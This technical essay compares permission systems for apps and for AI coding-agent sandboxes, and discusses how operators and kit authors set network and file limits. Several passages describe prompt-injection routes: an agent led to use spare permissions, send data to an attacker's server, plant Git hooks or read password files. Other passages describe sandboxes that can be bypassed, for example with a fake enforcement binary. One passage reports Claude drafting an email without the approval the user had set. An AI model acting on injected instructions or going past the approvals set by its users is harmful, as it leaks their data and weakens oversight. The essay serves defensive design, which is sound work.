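The survey also tested comprehension by showing each respondent three of eleven permission warnings and asking them to choose what each one would let an app do. Only eight of the 302 people who answered all three questions got them all right. The marking was strict, since a right answer had to include every correct option and no wrong ones, and 53% of answers included at least one correct option. Only 12 of 109 people fully understood the warning for internet access.

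Some mistakes probably came from Android's wording. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money". Thirty respondents knew it let an app place calls, but 27 thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card. The kit's author writes the description in Docker's credential prompt, and that description could mislead a user in the same way.

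Three interview participants said they used to read permissions but had stopped. At the time, about 90% of apps showed a warning. One woman had worried about apps that requested her location until she saw how many did.

The developers who run kits know more about software than the average phone owner did in 2011, so these percentages may not apply to them. But their expertise protects them less against approving prompts out of habit. Claude Code's users, who are mostly developers, approved nearly all of its prompts, though many of those prompts were probably harmless.

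A fifth of the interview participants could describe a specific occasion when they had cancelled an installation because of permissions. All but three mentioned reviews while choosing an app, and six had learned from reviews what a permission meant or why an app requested it. Felt and colleagues suggest that attentive users could protect others by writing about permissions in reviews.

A team that uses kits can assign one person to read the descriptor and the Dockerfile, and the others can then run the image by the digest that person checked. Reviews based on experience are less useful for agents than for apps. Most users of a coupon app run the same code in much the same way, so if it misbehaves, some of them may notice. An agent can work well for a thousand people and then leak the files of someone whose project contains an injected instruction.

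### Why authors request access early

Under Android's older model, developers could lose users each time an update added a dangerous permission, because people who didn't approve the update stayed on the old version. *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps* (Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2020) reports that most developers responded by requesting extra permissions in the first release, when users had to accept the list anyway, and keeping them for features they might add later.

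Kit authors would have the same incentive if a host checked every update for new access. Suppose the `claude-team` author expects to add a usage relay next year. If the first version lists the relay, users approve it along with everything else, and the later update causes no interruption. If the author waits, every user is asked to approve the relay when it is added, and some nightly jobs may stop. A strict check on updates can therefore make first requests broader, unless reviewers are willing to reject requests for access that the current version doesn't need.

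*Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (2012), by Wei, Gomez and colleagues, followed 237 popular apps through 1,703 versions over at least three years. The apps added 857 permissions and removed 183. Changes in Android itself accounted for fewer than 2% of the additions, so developers chose to make nearly all of them. About two thirds of the increases included at least one dangerous permission.

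The researchers also ran Stowaway, a tool that compares the permissions an app requests with the functions its code calls. A quarter of the apps requested more permissions than they used in both early and later versions. Another 19.6% began to do so as they added permissions, while 11.6% did so at first but later stopped.

Taylor and Martinovic (2017), in *To Update or Not to Update*, found slower growth in permissions across the whole Google Play Store. They compared snapshots of the store from October 2014 to September 2016 and counted only dangerous permissions. In an average quarter, 1.87% of apps added at least one, 1.42% removed at least one, and nearly 97% kept the same number. In two of the last three quarters, more apps reduced their permissions than increased them. Free apps and popular apps were more likely to add permissions.

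The two studies differ partly because Wei and colleagues chose successful apps that were still releasing new versions, while many apps in the store receive no updates. In an earlier paper, Taylor and Martinovic (2016) counted only updated apps and found that 13.8% requested additional permissions each quarter. That figure is more useful for estimating how often a user might be asked about new permissions, since an abandoned app or kit has no new version for the host to compare with the old one.

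Authors can also avoid a stricter system by staying with the old one. When Google introduced run-time approval, it gave developers about three years to move their apps to Android 6.0. *Delaying Informed Consent* (2019) followed 13,599 of the most popular apps for 24 months, found that apps with a history of excessive requests moved later, and described the delay as strategic. Some of those developers may instead have maintained their apps less carefully, which would also explain the excessive requests. Either way, a platform that keeps accepting an old format lets authors avoid its new approval prompts. Docker still accepts the first two kit formats, but it has since extended its credential approval to all kit formats.

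Excessive permissions are harder to identify for an agent than for an app. Stowaway can examine an app because the app's code contains a limited set of calls to protected functions. Claude Code can write a new script for each task and run it in a shell, so its program files don't show which hosts it will need. A team could compare the requested permissions with logs of past runs, but the next task may need a host that no past run used.

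Spare permissions are also more dangerous for an agent than for an app. If an app has permission to send text messages but contains no code that sends them, somebody has to change the app or break into it before the permission can be misused. An agent can start using a spare permission as soon as it reads an instruction to do so. If the `claude-team` author lists a relay a year early, any instruction injected during that year could get the agent to send data there too.

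### Permission groups and silent additions

Android sorts related permissions into groups so that it can ask users fewer questions. The contacts group, for example, contains permissions to read contacts, change them and list the accounts on the phone. In 2014, the Play Store began using these groups for app updates. Google explained that users with automatic updates would not have to review a new permission if they had already accepted its group (quoted in The Hacker News, 2014). Android 6.0 applied the same principle to run-time approval. Once a user has approved one permission in a group, Android grants the app any others it requests from that group.

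Calciati and colleagues demonstrated the risk with BirthDayDroid, a real app that reads the user's contacts to find birthdays. They wrote an update that also collected the names of the user's accounts and sent them to a server. The update needed a new permission, but Android granted it without asking the user because the app already held another permission in the contacts group.

The researchers then compared successive releases of real apps written for Android 6.0 or later. In one app store, about 17% of the apps had at some point added a dangerous permission that Android could grant silently. In AndroZoo, a much larger research archive, the figure was about 7%. The apps' code used at least 56% of these permissions.

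Some of the uses were hard to justify. Good Habit, a quiz that was supposed to teach children manners, requested access to the phone's accounts in a version published on 9 August 2016. A version published two days later also requested access to the contacts, and sent the whole contact list to a server when the app started. A host that compared individual permissions would have asked the user to approve the second version, but Android compared permission groups, and both permissions were in the same group.

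In the terms of the coverage test, the user approves one permission, G = {list accounts}, but Android uses the larger grant

G′ = {list accounts, read contacts, change contacts}.

Docker's credential flaw also accidentally granted more access than was approved, when `sbx` ignored the approved domains. Android intentionally widens grants through permission groups, which it documents, though few users are likely to know what each group contains.

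A kit host can also group permissions in its prompt, showing "GitHub access" instead of a longer list of domains and token rights, and still save the exact request. If it saved only "GitHub access" as the grant, a kit that at first only downloaded code could later publish it without the user being asked again.

#### Silent additions on current phones

The mechanism still works on Android 16. Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026), in *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*, built test apps for all nine groups of dangerous permissions. They approved one permission for each app, then installed an update that requested another from the same group. Android granted every addition without a dialog or notification.

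They also searched AndroZoo for apps that had done the same. Among 2.24 million apps with more than one version, 381,026 (17%) had added a permission within a group they already used. The figure needs some caution:

- The archive records what apps requested but not whether any user had approved the first permission, so it counts opportunities for silent approval.
- It goes back to 2013, before Android 6.0.
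- For 23% of the apps that added permissions, the two versions came from different app stores. Some users may never have received one as an update to the other.

The study's chart of yearly counts peaks at about 22,000 apps. Even thirteen years at that level would not add up to 381,026, so the chart must leave out many apps. The decline it shows after 2016 may therefore not be real.

Malware was slightly more likely than other software to add permissions in this way (odds ratio 1.35, where 1 means no association). The ratio fell to 1.05 when the researchers compared apps with similar numbers of permissions, but rose to 2.06 among the apps with the most permissions. More than 98% of the apps that silently gained permissions fell below the study's threshold for malware. If kits follow the same pattern, most escalations will be harmless, and users who learn this from experience may approve the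 rare hostile one too.

#### Smaller groups and update notices

Google has narrowed some of the groups. Android 9 moved access to call records out of the phone group, so permission to read the phone's status no longer included the call history. Android 10 added restrictions that the user cannot lift. For some permissions, including those for text messages and call records, the installer (for example, the Play Store) must allowlist the app before anyone can grant access. An organisation policy can similarly take the most dangerous decisions about a kit away from both its author and the user.

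Permissions can change groups without notice, according to Android Developers. An approval can therefore cover different access after a system update. A kit host that saved approvals by group would have the same problem whenever its maker revised the groups.

Another remedy is to tell the user about additions. Akanji and colleagues wrote a small program that saves each app's list of permissions and compares it with the next version's. If the new version adds a permission to an approved group, the program notifies the user. In 96 days on a phone with 214 apps, it found 23 additions in 13 apps, about one every four days, which seems few enough for people to read. They tested only one phone, so we can't tell from the study how people in general would react, and they did not test whether people would understand the notifications.

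The notice also comes after Android has granted the permission, and the user can withdraw only the whole group. Someone who doesn't want an app to see their videos may have to stop it from seeing their photos too. A kit host, by contrast, can compare the descriptors before it starts the new version, then withhold access to a single host or port and let the agent keep the rest.

#### Data that passes from one app to another

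Even a precise list can omit access that an app gets through other software. Android developers can define their own permissions to control which other apps may read their app's data. If they leave the protection level at its default, Android gives that permission to any app that requests it. An app with no access to the phone's contacts may therefore be able to read a copy that another app has stored.

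Akanji and colleagues found 307 pairs of apps from different developers in which one app's code requested data from the other in this way. They tested 39 pairs on Android 16, and in every case a test app without any dangerous permissions obtained the data. The exposed data included contacts, login credentials, locations and, in one case, medical records.

Two mixins in one sandbox can create a similar route for data. Android separates the two apps, so one has to expose the data to the other, whereas an agent can copy a file between tools from different mixins.

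Many of the requests came from third-party libraries in the apps. Libraries alone made the requests in 126 of the 273 pairs for which the researchers could find the calling code. A kit also contains libraries that its author did not write, and a compromised library could probably use any host that the author requested for Claude Code.

### Chrome extensions and the cost of a new warning

A Chrome extension's `manifest.json` file lists the permissions it requests, including which websites it would be able to read or change. Chrome warns users about the riskier requests when they install the extension. For example, a request for access to every site produces a warning that the extension can read and change all the user's data on all websites, but a request to store the extension's own settings produces no warning.

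Chrome normally updates extensions without asking the user. If a new version requires a permission that causes a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts. It doesn't ask about added permissions that cause no warning or that an earlier warning already covers. For example, the `tabs` permission normally causes a warning about browsing history, but an extension that can already read every website can add `tabs` without a new warning.

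Chrome's method is a coarse coverage check that uses warnings instead of exact permissions. It avoids asking users about trivial changes, but it depends on Google's judgement of what deserves a warning. That judgement would be harder to make for agent permissions, because a request for one more web host looks minor unless the agent also has access to private files.

A disabled extension can lose users, so developers have a reason to request access to all websites in the first version. Chrome also offers optional permissions, which the developer lists in the manifest but the extension requests only when a feature needs them. The user can refuse without losing the other features. Another permission, `activeTab`, lets an extension work on the current page after the user clicks the extension, and it causes no warning at installation.

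Optional permissions would suit the invented relay in `claude-team`. The author could list the relay's permission as optional in the first version, and the host could ask for it only when the user turned on spending reports. Chrome lets an extension request an optional permission only in response to a user action, such as a click. An agent's host would need the same rule. Otherwise, an injected instruction could make the agent repeat the request until the user got tired and agreed.

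None of this helps if an attacker uses permissions that an extension already has. In December 2024, an attacker tricked an employee of the security company Cyberhaven, gained access to publish its Chrome extension, and released a malicious version that collected cookies and login sessions. Browsers installed it automatically for about a day. Chrome would have disabled the extension if the new version had caused a new permission warning, so the attacker presumably used only permissions that users had already accepted.

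The attacker still had to publish a new version, and investigators could compare its code with the previous one. But an agent can misuse its access without any update, so the image might be exactly the one the team had approved. After an incident, they would need a record of what the agent read and did.

### Flatpak and broad access to files

Of the three systems, Flatpak is technically the closest to Docker's kits. It runs Linux desktop programs in a sandbox and stores their permissions in a metadata file inside the package. A text editor's file might include these lines:

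```ini
[Context]
shared=network;
filesystems=home;
```

The first setting gives the editor network access that can't be limited to particular hosts. The second lets it read and change files in the user's home directory. Flatpak can also distribute programs as OCI images, as the Linux distribution Fedora does for its own Flatpaks. The permissions are then part of the image's metadata, as they are in a version 3 kit.

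When a user runs `flatpak update` in a terminal, Flatpak lists any new permissions a program requests and asks whether to continue. A user who declines keeps the installed version. The question covers the whole update, so the user can't accept the new software and refuse one permission at that point. Scripts often add the option `-y`, which answers yes to every question. Flatpak still compares the versions correctly, but it may be that nobody reads the list.

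Users can change a program's permissions themselves. This command stops the editor from using the home directory:

```sh
flatpak override --user --nofilesystem=home org.example.Editor
```

Flatpak stores the override separately from the package, so an update does not remove it. A kit user can get much the same effect for network access with a local deny rule, which stays in force whatever the next version requests.

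Critics have long complained that many Flatpak packages request access to the entire home directory or even most of the computer's files. A hostile program with write access to the home directory can add a command to `.bashrc`, which the user's shell runs outside the sandbox when they open a terminal. The sandbox therefore offers little protection against such a program, even though the package declares its permissions accurately.

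The project responds that older desktop programs were written to open files anywhere and would stop working without broad access. For newer or adapted programs, Flatpak offers portals. When the user chooses "Open", a file window running outside the sandbox appears, and the program gets access only to the file the user selects. Portals are a good solution where developers adopt them, but packages that still request the whole home directory remain as exposed as the critics say.

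A coding agent could not use a portal for every file, because it may open hundreds in one task and has to choose most of them itself. Docker's workspace applies the portal idea to a whole directory. The user selects the project, and the kit cannot choose a different one. Unless the user gives the agent a separate copy of the project, it can still leave a Git hook that later runs outside the sandbox, much as a Flatpak program can alter `.bashrc`.

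Broad file access is also riskier for an agent than for a text editor. Even without malicious code, an agent with access to the home directory may open a password file because it is following an instruction in a README, whereas an editor with the same access mostly opens the files its user selects.

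## Agent sandboxes that keep the policy outside the image

A kit's permission requests come from its author. Several other systems leave most of the rules to the operator, meaning the person or company that runs the agent, and store them outside the image:

- OpenShell is NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, which NVIDIA describes as an early preview.
- GitLab Duo runs agents, in jobs called flows, on the machines that build and test a team's code.
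- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands on the user's computer under a chosen set of limits.
- Kubernetes can check a workload against its administrators' rules and reject it before it starts.
- Docker Agent runs agents from YAML files, which may come from strangers, and merges their rules with the user's own.

| System | Who writes the rules | Storage | Who approves them | Review of changes | If enforcement is unavailable |
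|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | The operator | A YAML file loaded into OpenShell | The operator | Format checks; a person can review rules the agent proposes | By default, the sandbox starts without the missing file limits |
| GitLab Duo | Group owners or administrators; projects can add rules | GitLab's settings and a file in the project | Group owners or administrators set the baseline | Merge-request approval for the project's file | The flow runs unsandboxed unless a setting forbids it |
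| Codex | The user or a company administrator | Configuration files | The user, by selecting a profile | None described | Codex refuses policies it cannot enforce |
| Kubernetes | Cluster administrators | The cluster | Cluster administrators | The administrators' own process | With `failurePolicy: Fail`, the cluster rejects the request |
| Docker Agent | The agent's author and the user | The agent's YAML file and the user's settings | The user, by running the agent | None described | Not described; Docker recommends a sandbox for real isolation |

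### Rules for programs, requests and files

An OpenShell operator passes a policy file to the command that creates the sandbox. This entry, shortened from NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, lets Python's package installer connect to the public package index:

```yaml
network_policies:
  pypi:
    endpoints:
      - host: pypi.org
        port: 443
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/pip
```

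The proxy allows a connection only if the destination and the program match the same entry, whereas a kit's network rule does not distinguish between programs.

According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the proxy identifies the program by querying the Linux kernel for the executable that opened the connection and checking which programs started it. The proxy also stores a hash of the executable on first use and blocks the connection if the file later changes. A program replaced before its first connection would pass this check, because the proxy would have no earlier hash to compare. The agent can also run `pip` itself, so the rule limits which program connects but not why the agent runs it.

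The policy is stored outside the image but still has to match it. If an image keeps `pip` in a different directory from the one the policy lists, the connection fails until the operator corrects the path.

OpenShell can also inspect individual web requests. One of NVIDIA's examples lets an agent read from GitHub's API, write to one repository, and only create or edit issues in another. The proxy would block an ordinary API request to publish a gist, but the example also permits every request to `/graphql`, where the request body specifies the operation. The rules check only the method and path, so the agent might change other repositories through that address if its token allowed it. NVIDIA's guidance recommends separate GraphQL rules for such cases.

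When a request uses a credential, OpenShell compares the request's host, port and path with the destination recorded for that credential, according to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*. If they differ, it rejects the request. Docker's proxy had no such check before version 0.55.0.

Codex applies its rules to files as well as network destinations. OpenAI's *Permissions* calls a named set of these rules a permission profile. The built-in `:workspace` profile lets commands write in the project but keeps the `.git` and `.codex` directories read-only. An agent under this profile can't add a Git hook in the usual place, whereas an agent in Docker's default workspace can. But by default Codex can read files almost anywhere on the computer, according to OpenAI, while a Docker sandbox normally contains only the project and whatever else the user has shared.

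Kubernetes administrators can enforce the "restricted" Pod Security Standard, which rejects a workload that requests privileged mode or direct access to the server's files. The check runs before the image starts, so nothing inside the image can influence it. It covers only the workload's settings, so the cluster would need extra software to read a kit's descriptor.

The same mechanism can restrict an agent that manages the cluster. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives an example policy that lets the agent change how many copies of a service are running but not reduce the number to zero or delete the service. The rule holds even if the agent uses a stolen token to contact the cluster directly. It blocks only the actions it names, so an agent could still take the service down by replacing its image with a broken one. The paper proposes ways to test the design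 but reports no measurements.

### Who can loosen a rule

GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes two modes that group owners can choose between. In flexible mode, a project can add permitted domains to the group's baseline. In strict mode, GitLab ignores the project's additions but still accepts its denials, so the project can only tighten the policy. The project's rules are in `agent-config.yml`. GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* relies on branch protection and merge-request approval to guard this file, which helps only if the project uses them.

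A company can limit its Codex users to a list of approved profiles. Codex then rejects any other profile, including built-in ones added in future versions, so an update can't give users a looser option. Without such a list, users can select `:danger-full-access`, which removes the local limits.

Codex users can also disable a careful profile by accident. If any configuration file that Codex loads contains the older `sandbox_mode` setting, Codex uses the old settings and ignores the profile, unless the company has set its own list. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* says Codex loads a project's configuration only after the user has trusted the project, so trusting a project could presumably bring back the old setting.

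When an operator sets a global policy in OpenShell, it replaces the policies of individual sandboxes, and OpenShell rejects changes to those policies until the operator removes the global one. This gives the operator firm control, but one policy has to suit every agent. If one agent needs a package registry and another needs a customer database, both agents get access to both resources, except where the rules name different programs.

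Docker Agent lets the author of an agent suggest a safety mode. In `strict` mode it asks before every tool call, while `autonomous` normally runs them all without asking. Docker's *Permissions* sets out which choice applies to a new session:

1. an option on the command line
2. the user's saved settings
3. the author's setting for that agent
4. the author's setting for the whole file
5. Docker Agent's own default

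Docker sums this up as "author defaults never outrank you", but a user who hasn't chosen a mode gets the author's, even if it is `autonomous`.

The principle also covers only the mode, which an author can override with individual allow rules. If a user selects `strict` and runs a stranger's agent whose file allows every shell command, Docker Agent will run those commands without asking. An author's rule to ask first is weaker, because the three looser modes override it. The user can block commands with a deny rule in their own settings, which no author can override. Docker warns that none of these checks is a security boundary for untrusted agents.

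### When the sandbox cannot enforce its policy

GitLab's sandbox depends on the Anthropic Sandbox Runtime (SRT), a program inside the image. GitLab's standard image includes it, but a team's own image may not. The job also needs permission to create the isolated environment. If either is missing, the flow runs without a sandbox and can connect to anything its machine can reach. GitLab prints a warning in the job log and explains that running without the sandbox keeps flows working.

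Owners and administrators can turn on a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes the job fail instead. Projects cannot turn it off. Even then, GitLab only looks for a command named `srt`, so a project with a custom image could supply a program of that name that applies no limits. The image's author would then control whether the group owner's policy had any effect. GitLab suggests a firewall on the machine that runs the job, where the image cannot replace it.

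OpenShell restricts file access through Landlock, a feature of newer Linux kernels. If the kernel lacks Landlock, the sandbox logs a serious warning and starts anyway, unless the operator has selected `hard_requirement`, which stops the launch. OpenShell's method and path rules also start in audit mode, in which the proxy logs violations but lets the requests through. Until the operator switches to `enforce`, even a detailed GitHub policy won't block any requests to GitHub, although hosts outside the policy stay blocked.

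Codex usually refuses to run a command if the operating system cannot enforce the profile. On Windows, it has a fallback with weaker network isolation. The profiles cover only local commands, and connected tool servers and browsers have separate controls.

In Kubernetes, setting `failurePolicy: Fail` makes the cluster reject a change if it cannot evaluate the rule. For an unattended agent with access to private code, failing is usually better than logging a warning, because the agent may finish its work before anyone reads the log.

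### A survey of permissions set by users

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) studied systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. They collected 30 candidates by following references from influential papers and kept the 21 that fit. Of these, eight were peer-reviewed publications, 12 were preprints and one was an open-source system without a paper. They also tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex.

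Their taxonomy follows a permission through three stages:

- **Specification** is how the user states a rule and how the system stores it. Users may write ordinary sentences, choose from fixed options, label data as private or public, or write structured rules or code. Five systems have no way for users to state rules.
- **Derivation** turns the user's choice into the stored rule. Some systems use the choice exactly as given, some translate it with ordinary code, and others have a language model translate it or predict what the user would want.
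- **Enforcement** is how the system detects a violation while the agent runs.

The research systems mostly enforce rules with ordinary code. A system can appear in more than one row of this table:

| Enforcement method | Number of the 21 systems |
|---|---|
| Ordinary code checks the action | 12 |
| A language model judges the action | 3 |
| A language model writes the code that checks it | 4 |
| The user decides each case | 3 |
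| An outside tool supplies the check | 1 |
| The system relies on the agent to comply | 1 |

Four of the five commercial agents prompted the user at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission, and the researchers could not turn the questions off. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. Michael and Roesner argue that users of commercial agents often have to choose between frequent prompts and a language model that reviews actions with little explanation. They cite earlier research on fatigue from privacy prompts but did not measure it themselves.

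Michael and Roesner's most specific finding is that Claude created an email draft without asking, although they had set that action to "Needs approval". Claude's log marked the action as requiring no approval. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July 2026. They conclude that a language model had approved the action, but this is less certain because they could not inspect Claude's internal code, and Claude's own explanation is weak evidence. The log does show that the setting failed to trigger an approval request. A draft is fairly harmless, but a user who relied on the same setting for sending or deleting messages would want to know about the failure.

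Revoking access was also difficult. When the researchers reopened an old session in Claude Cowork, it still had access to a folder, and they found no way to withdraw that access within the app. Only six of the 21 research systems clearly let users change or revoke permissions later.

Michael and Roesner conclude that no research system fully combines little work for the user, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement. However, their lists place the system FORGE under all three headings. They may have judged that it fell short on one of them, but they do not explain the discrepancy. The first author did most of the classification, so other researchers might classify some systems differently.

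The survey excluded designs that apply the same rules to every user, and it did not compare rules written by authors with rules written by operators. It does show that good rules from either source can still fail when the software interprets or enforces them. The Codex test focused on its menus, so it may have missed the detailed profiles that users write in configuration files.

### What authors and operators know

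The `claude-team` author knows that Claude Code needs `api.anthropic.com`, which header carries the key, and which connections it needs only during setup. An operator without this information has to discover it. NVIDIA recommends starting with a minimal OpenShell policy, then checking the log of blocked requests and adding what the agent needs. That works, but each missing entry interrupts a task, and the log contains only what the agent has tried so far. If an injected instruction made the agent try to contact an attacker's server, that server would appear in the same log, and an operator who approved every entry to get the agent working would allow the connection.

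Operators under time pressure may therefore allow too much. GitLab offers a ready-made list of well over 100 domains for package registries and development tools. It includes `gist.github.com` and `*.s3.amazonaws.com`, where an attacker could have an account to receive files. GitLab leaves the list off by default and warns that agents could send data out through these domains. A kit's author could probably have named the two or three registries the project needed.

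But the author does not know what else is on the operator's network or which data the company has promised to keep private. The author also suffers little if a broad request causes harm. On Android, many developers requested more permissions than their apps used.

The operator should therefore make the final decision, because the operator's data and accounts are at risk. The author's list is still useful evidence of what the software needs. Without it, the operator has to guess or experiment, and both tend to produce broad rules.

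### Combining a request with a ceiling

The host can use both lists by setting a ceiling, which is the most access the operator will allow any agent of a given kind. If R is the set of requested actions, as in the coverage test, and C is the set the ceiling permits, the user can approve only actions in both sets, R ∩ C.

In this invented example, a company permits Anthropic's API and the public registry for JavaScript packages. A kit requests Anthropic's API and a relay:

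| Destination | In the kit's request? | Under the ceiling? | Author's list alone | Operator's list alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `api.anthropic.com` | Yes | Yes | Open | Open | Open |
| `relay.example.net` | Yes | No | Open | Blocked | Blocked |
| `registry.npmjs.org` | No | Yes | Blocked | Open | Blocked |

The ceiling blocks the relay, however persuasively the author describes it. The request also narrows the operator's list. This agent declares no need for the package registry, so an injected instruction cannot make the agent use it. The operator can therefore keep a fairly broad ceiling without giving all of it to every agent. Docker has both lists, but under an organisation policy it ignores the kit's allow rules. The agent then presumably gets everything the organisation allows, even if its kit requested only one host.

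At launch, the host would:

1. read the requests in the image
2. refuse anything above the ceiling without asking the user, who has no power to approve it
3. apply the coverage test to the remaining requests and ask the user about anything new
4. enforce the result on every request the agent makes

The operator can review the requests that the host refused at the second step. This lets the operator decide a specific question, such as whether `claude-team` may use a relay, instead of reading through a log of blocked connections. If the operator later lowers the ceiling, the host should apply the change to running sandboxes too, because an old approval may now exceed it.

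The host doesn't need to limit denials. It can accept them from the author, the user and the operator, as GitLab does in strict mode, because the worst result is an agent that can't do its job.

A ceiling written as a list has the same weakness as the coverage test, because it covers each kind of access separately. Podala Narasimha recommends limiting combinations instead, following a rule Meta calls the "Agents Rule of Two". An agent can usually do serious harm only if it reads untrusted text, can reach sensitive data or powerful actions, and can send data out or change something. Taking away any one of the three limits the damage. A host could allow any two but require a person's approval for the third. Most coding agents need all three, however, so their operators would still have to decide which outside destinations to accept.

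NVIDIA is building a policy prover that uses formal logic to show that permissions stay within the operator's boundary or to identify an action that exceeds it. The result depends on how well the prover's model matches the real services. In the GitHub example, a model that ignored the contents of GraphQL requests would miss the changes those requests could make.

OpenShell also lets a running agent propose a narrow new rule after the proxy blocks a connection. NVIDIA's *Policy Advisor* tells reviewers to approve the proposal only if the rule itself matches the access they intend to grant. This is sensible because injected text could have shaped the agent's explanation. In a pull request of May 2026, OpenShell contributor zredlined (2026) describes a version that approves a proposal automatically in about a second if the prover finds no new risk, and sends the others to a person. This would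 spare people many routine questions, but an attacker who had redirected the agent could also obtain any access that the prover did not flag as a new risk. An operator who turned on this feature would need a tighter ceiling than one who expected a person to read every request.
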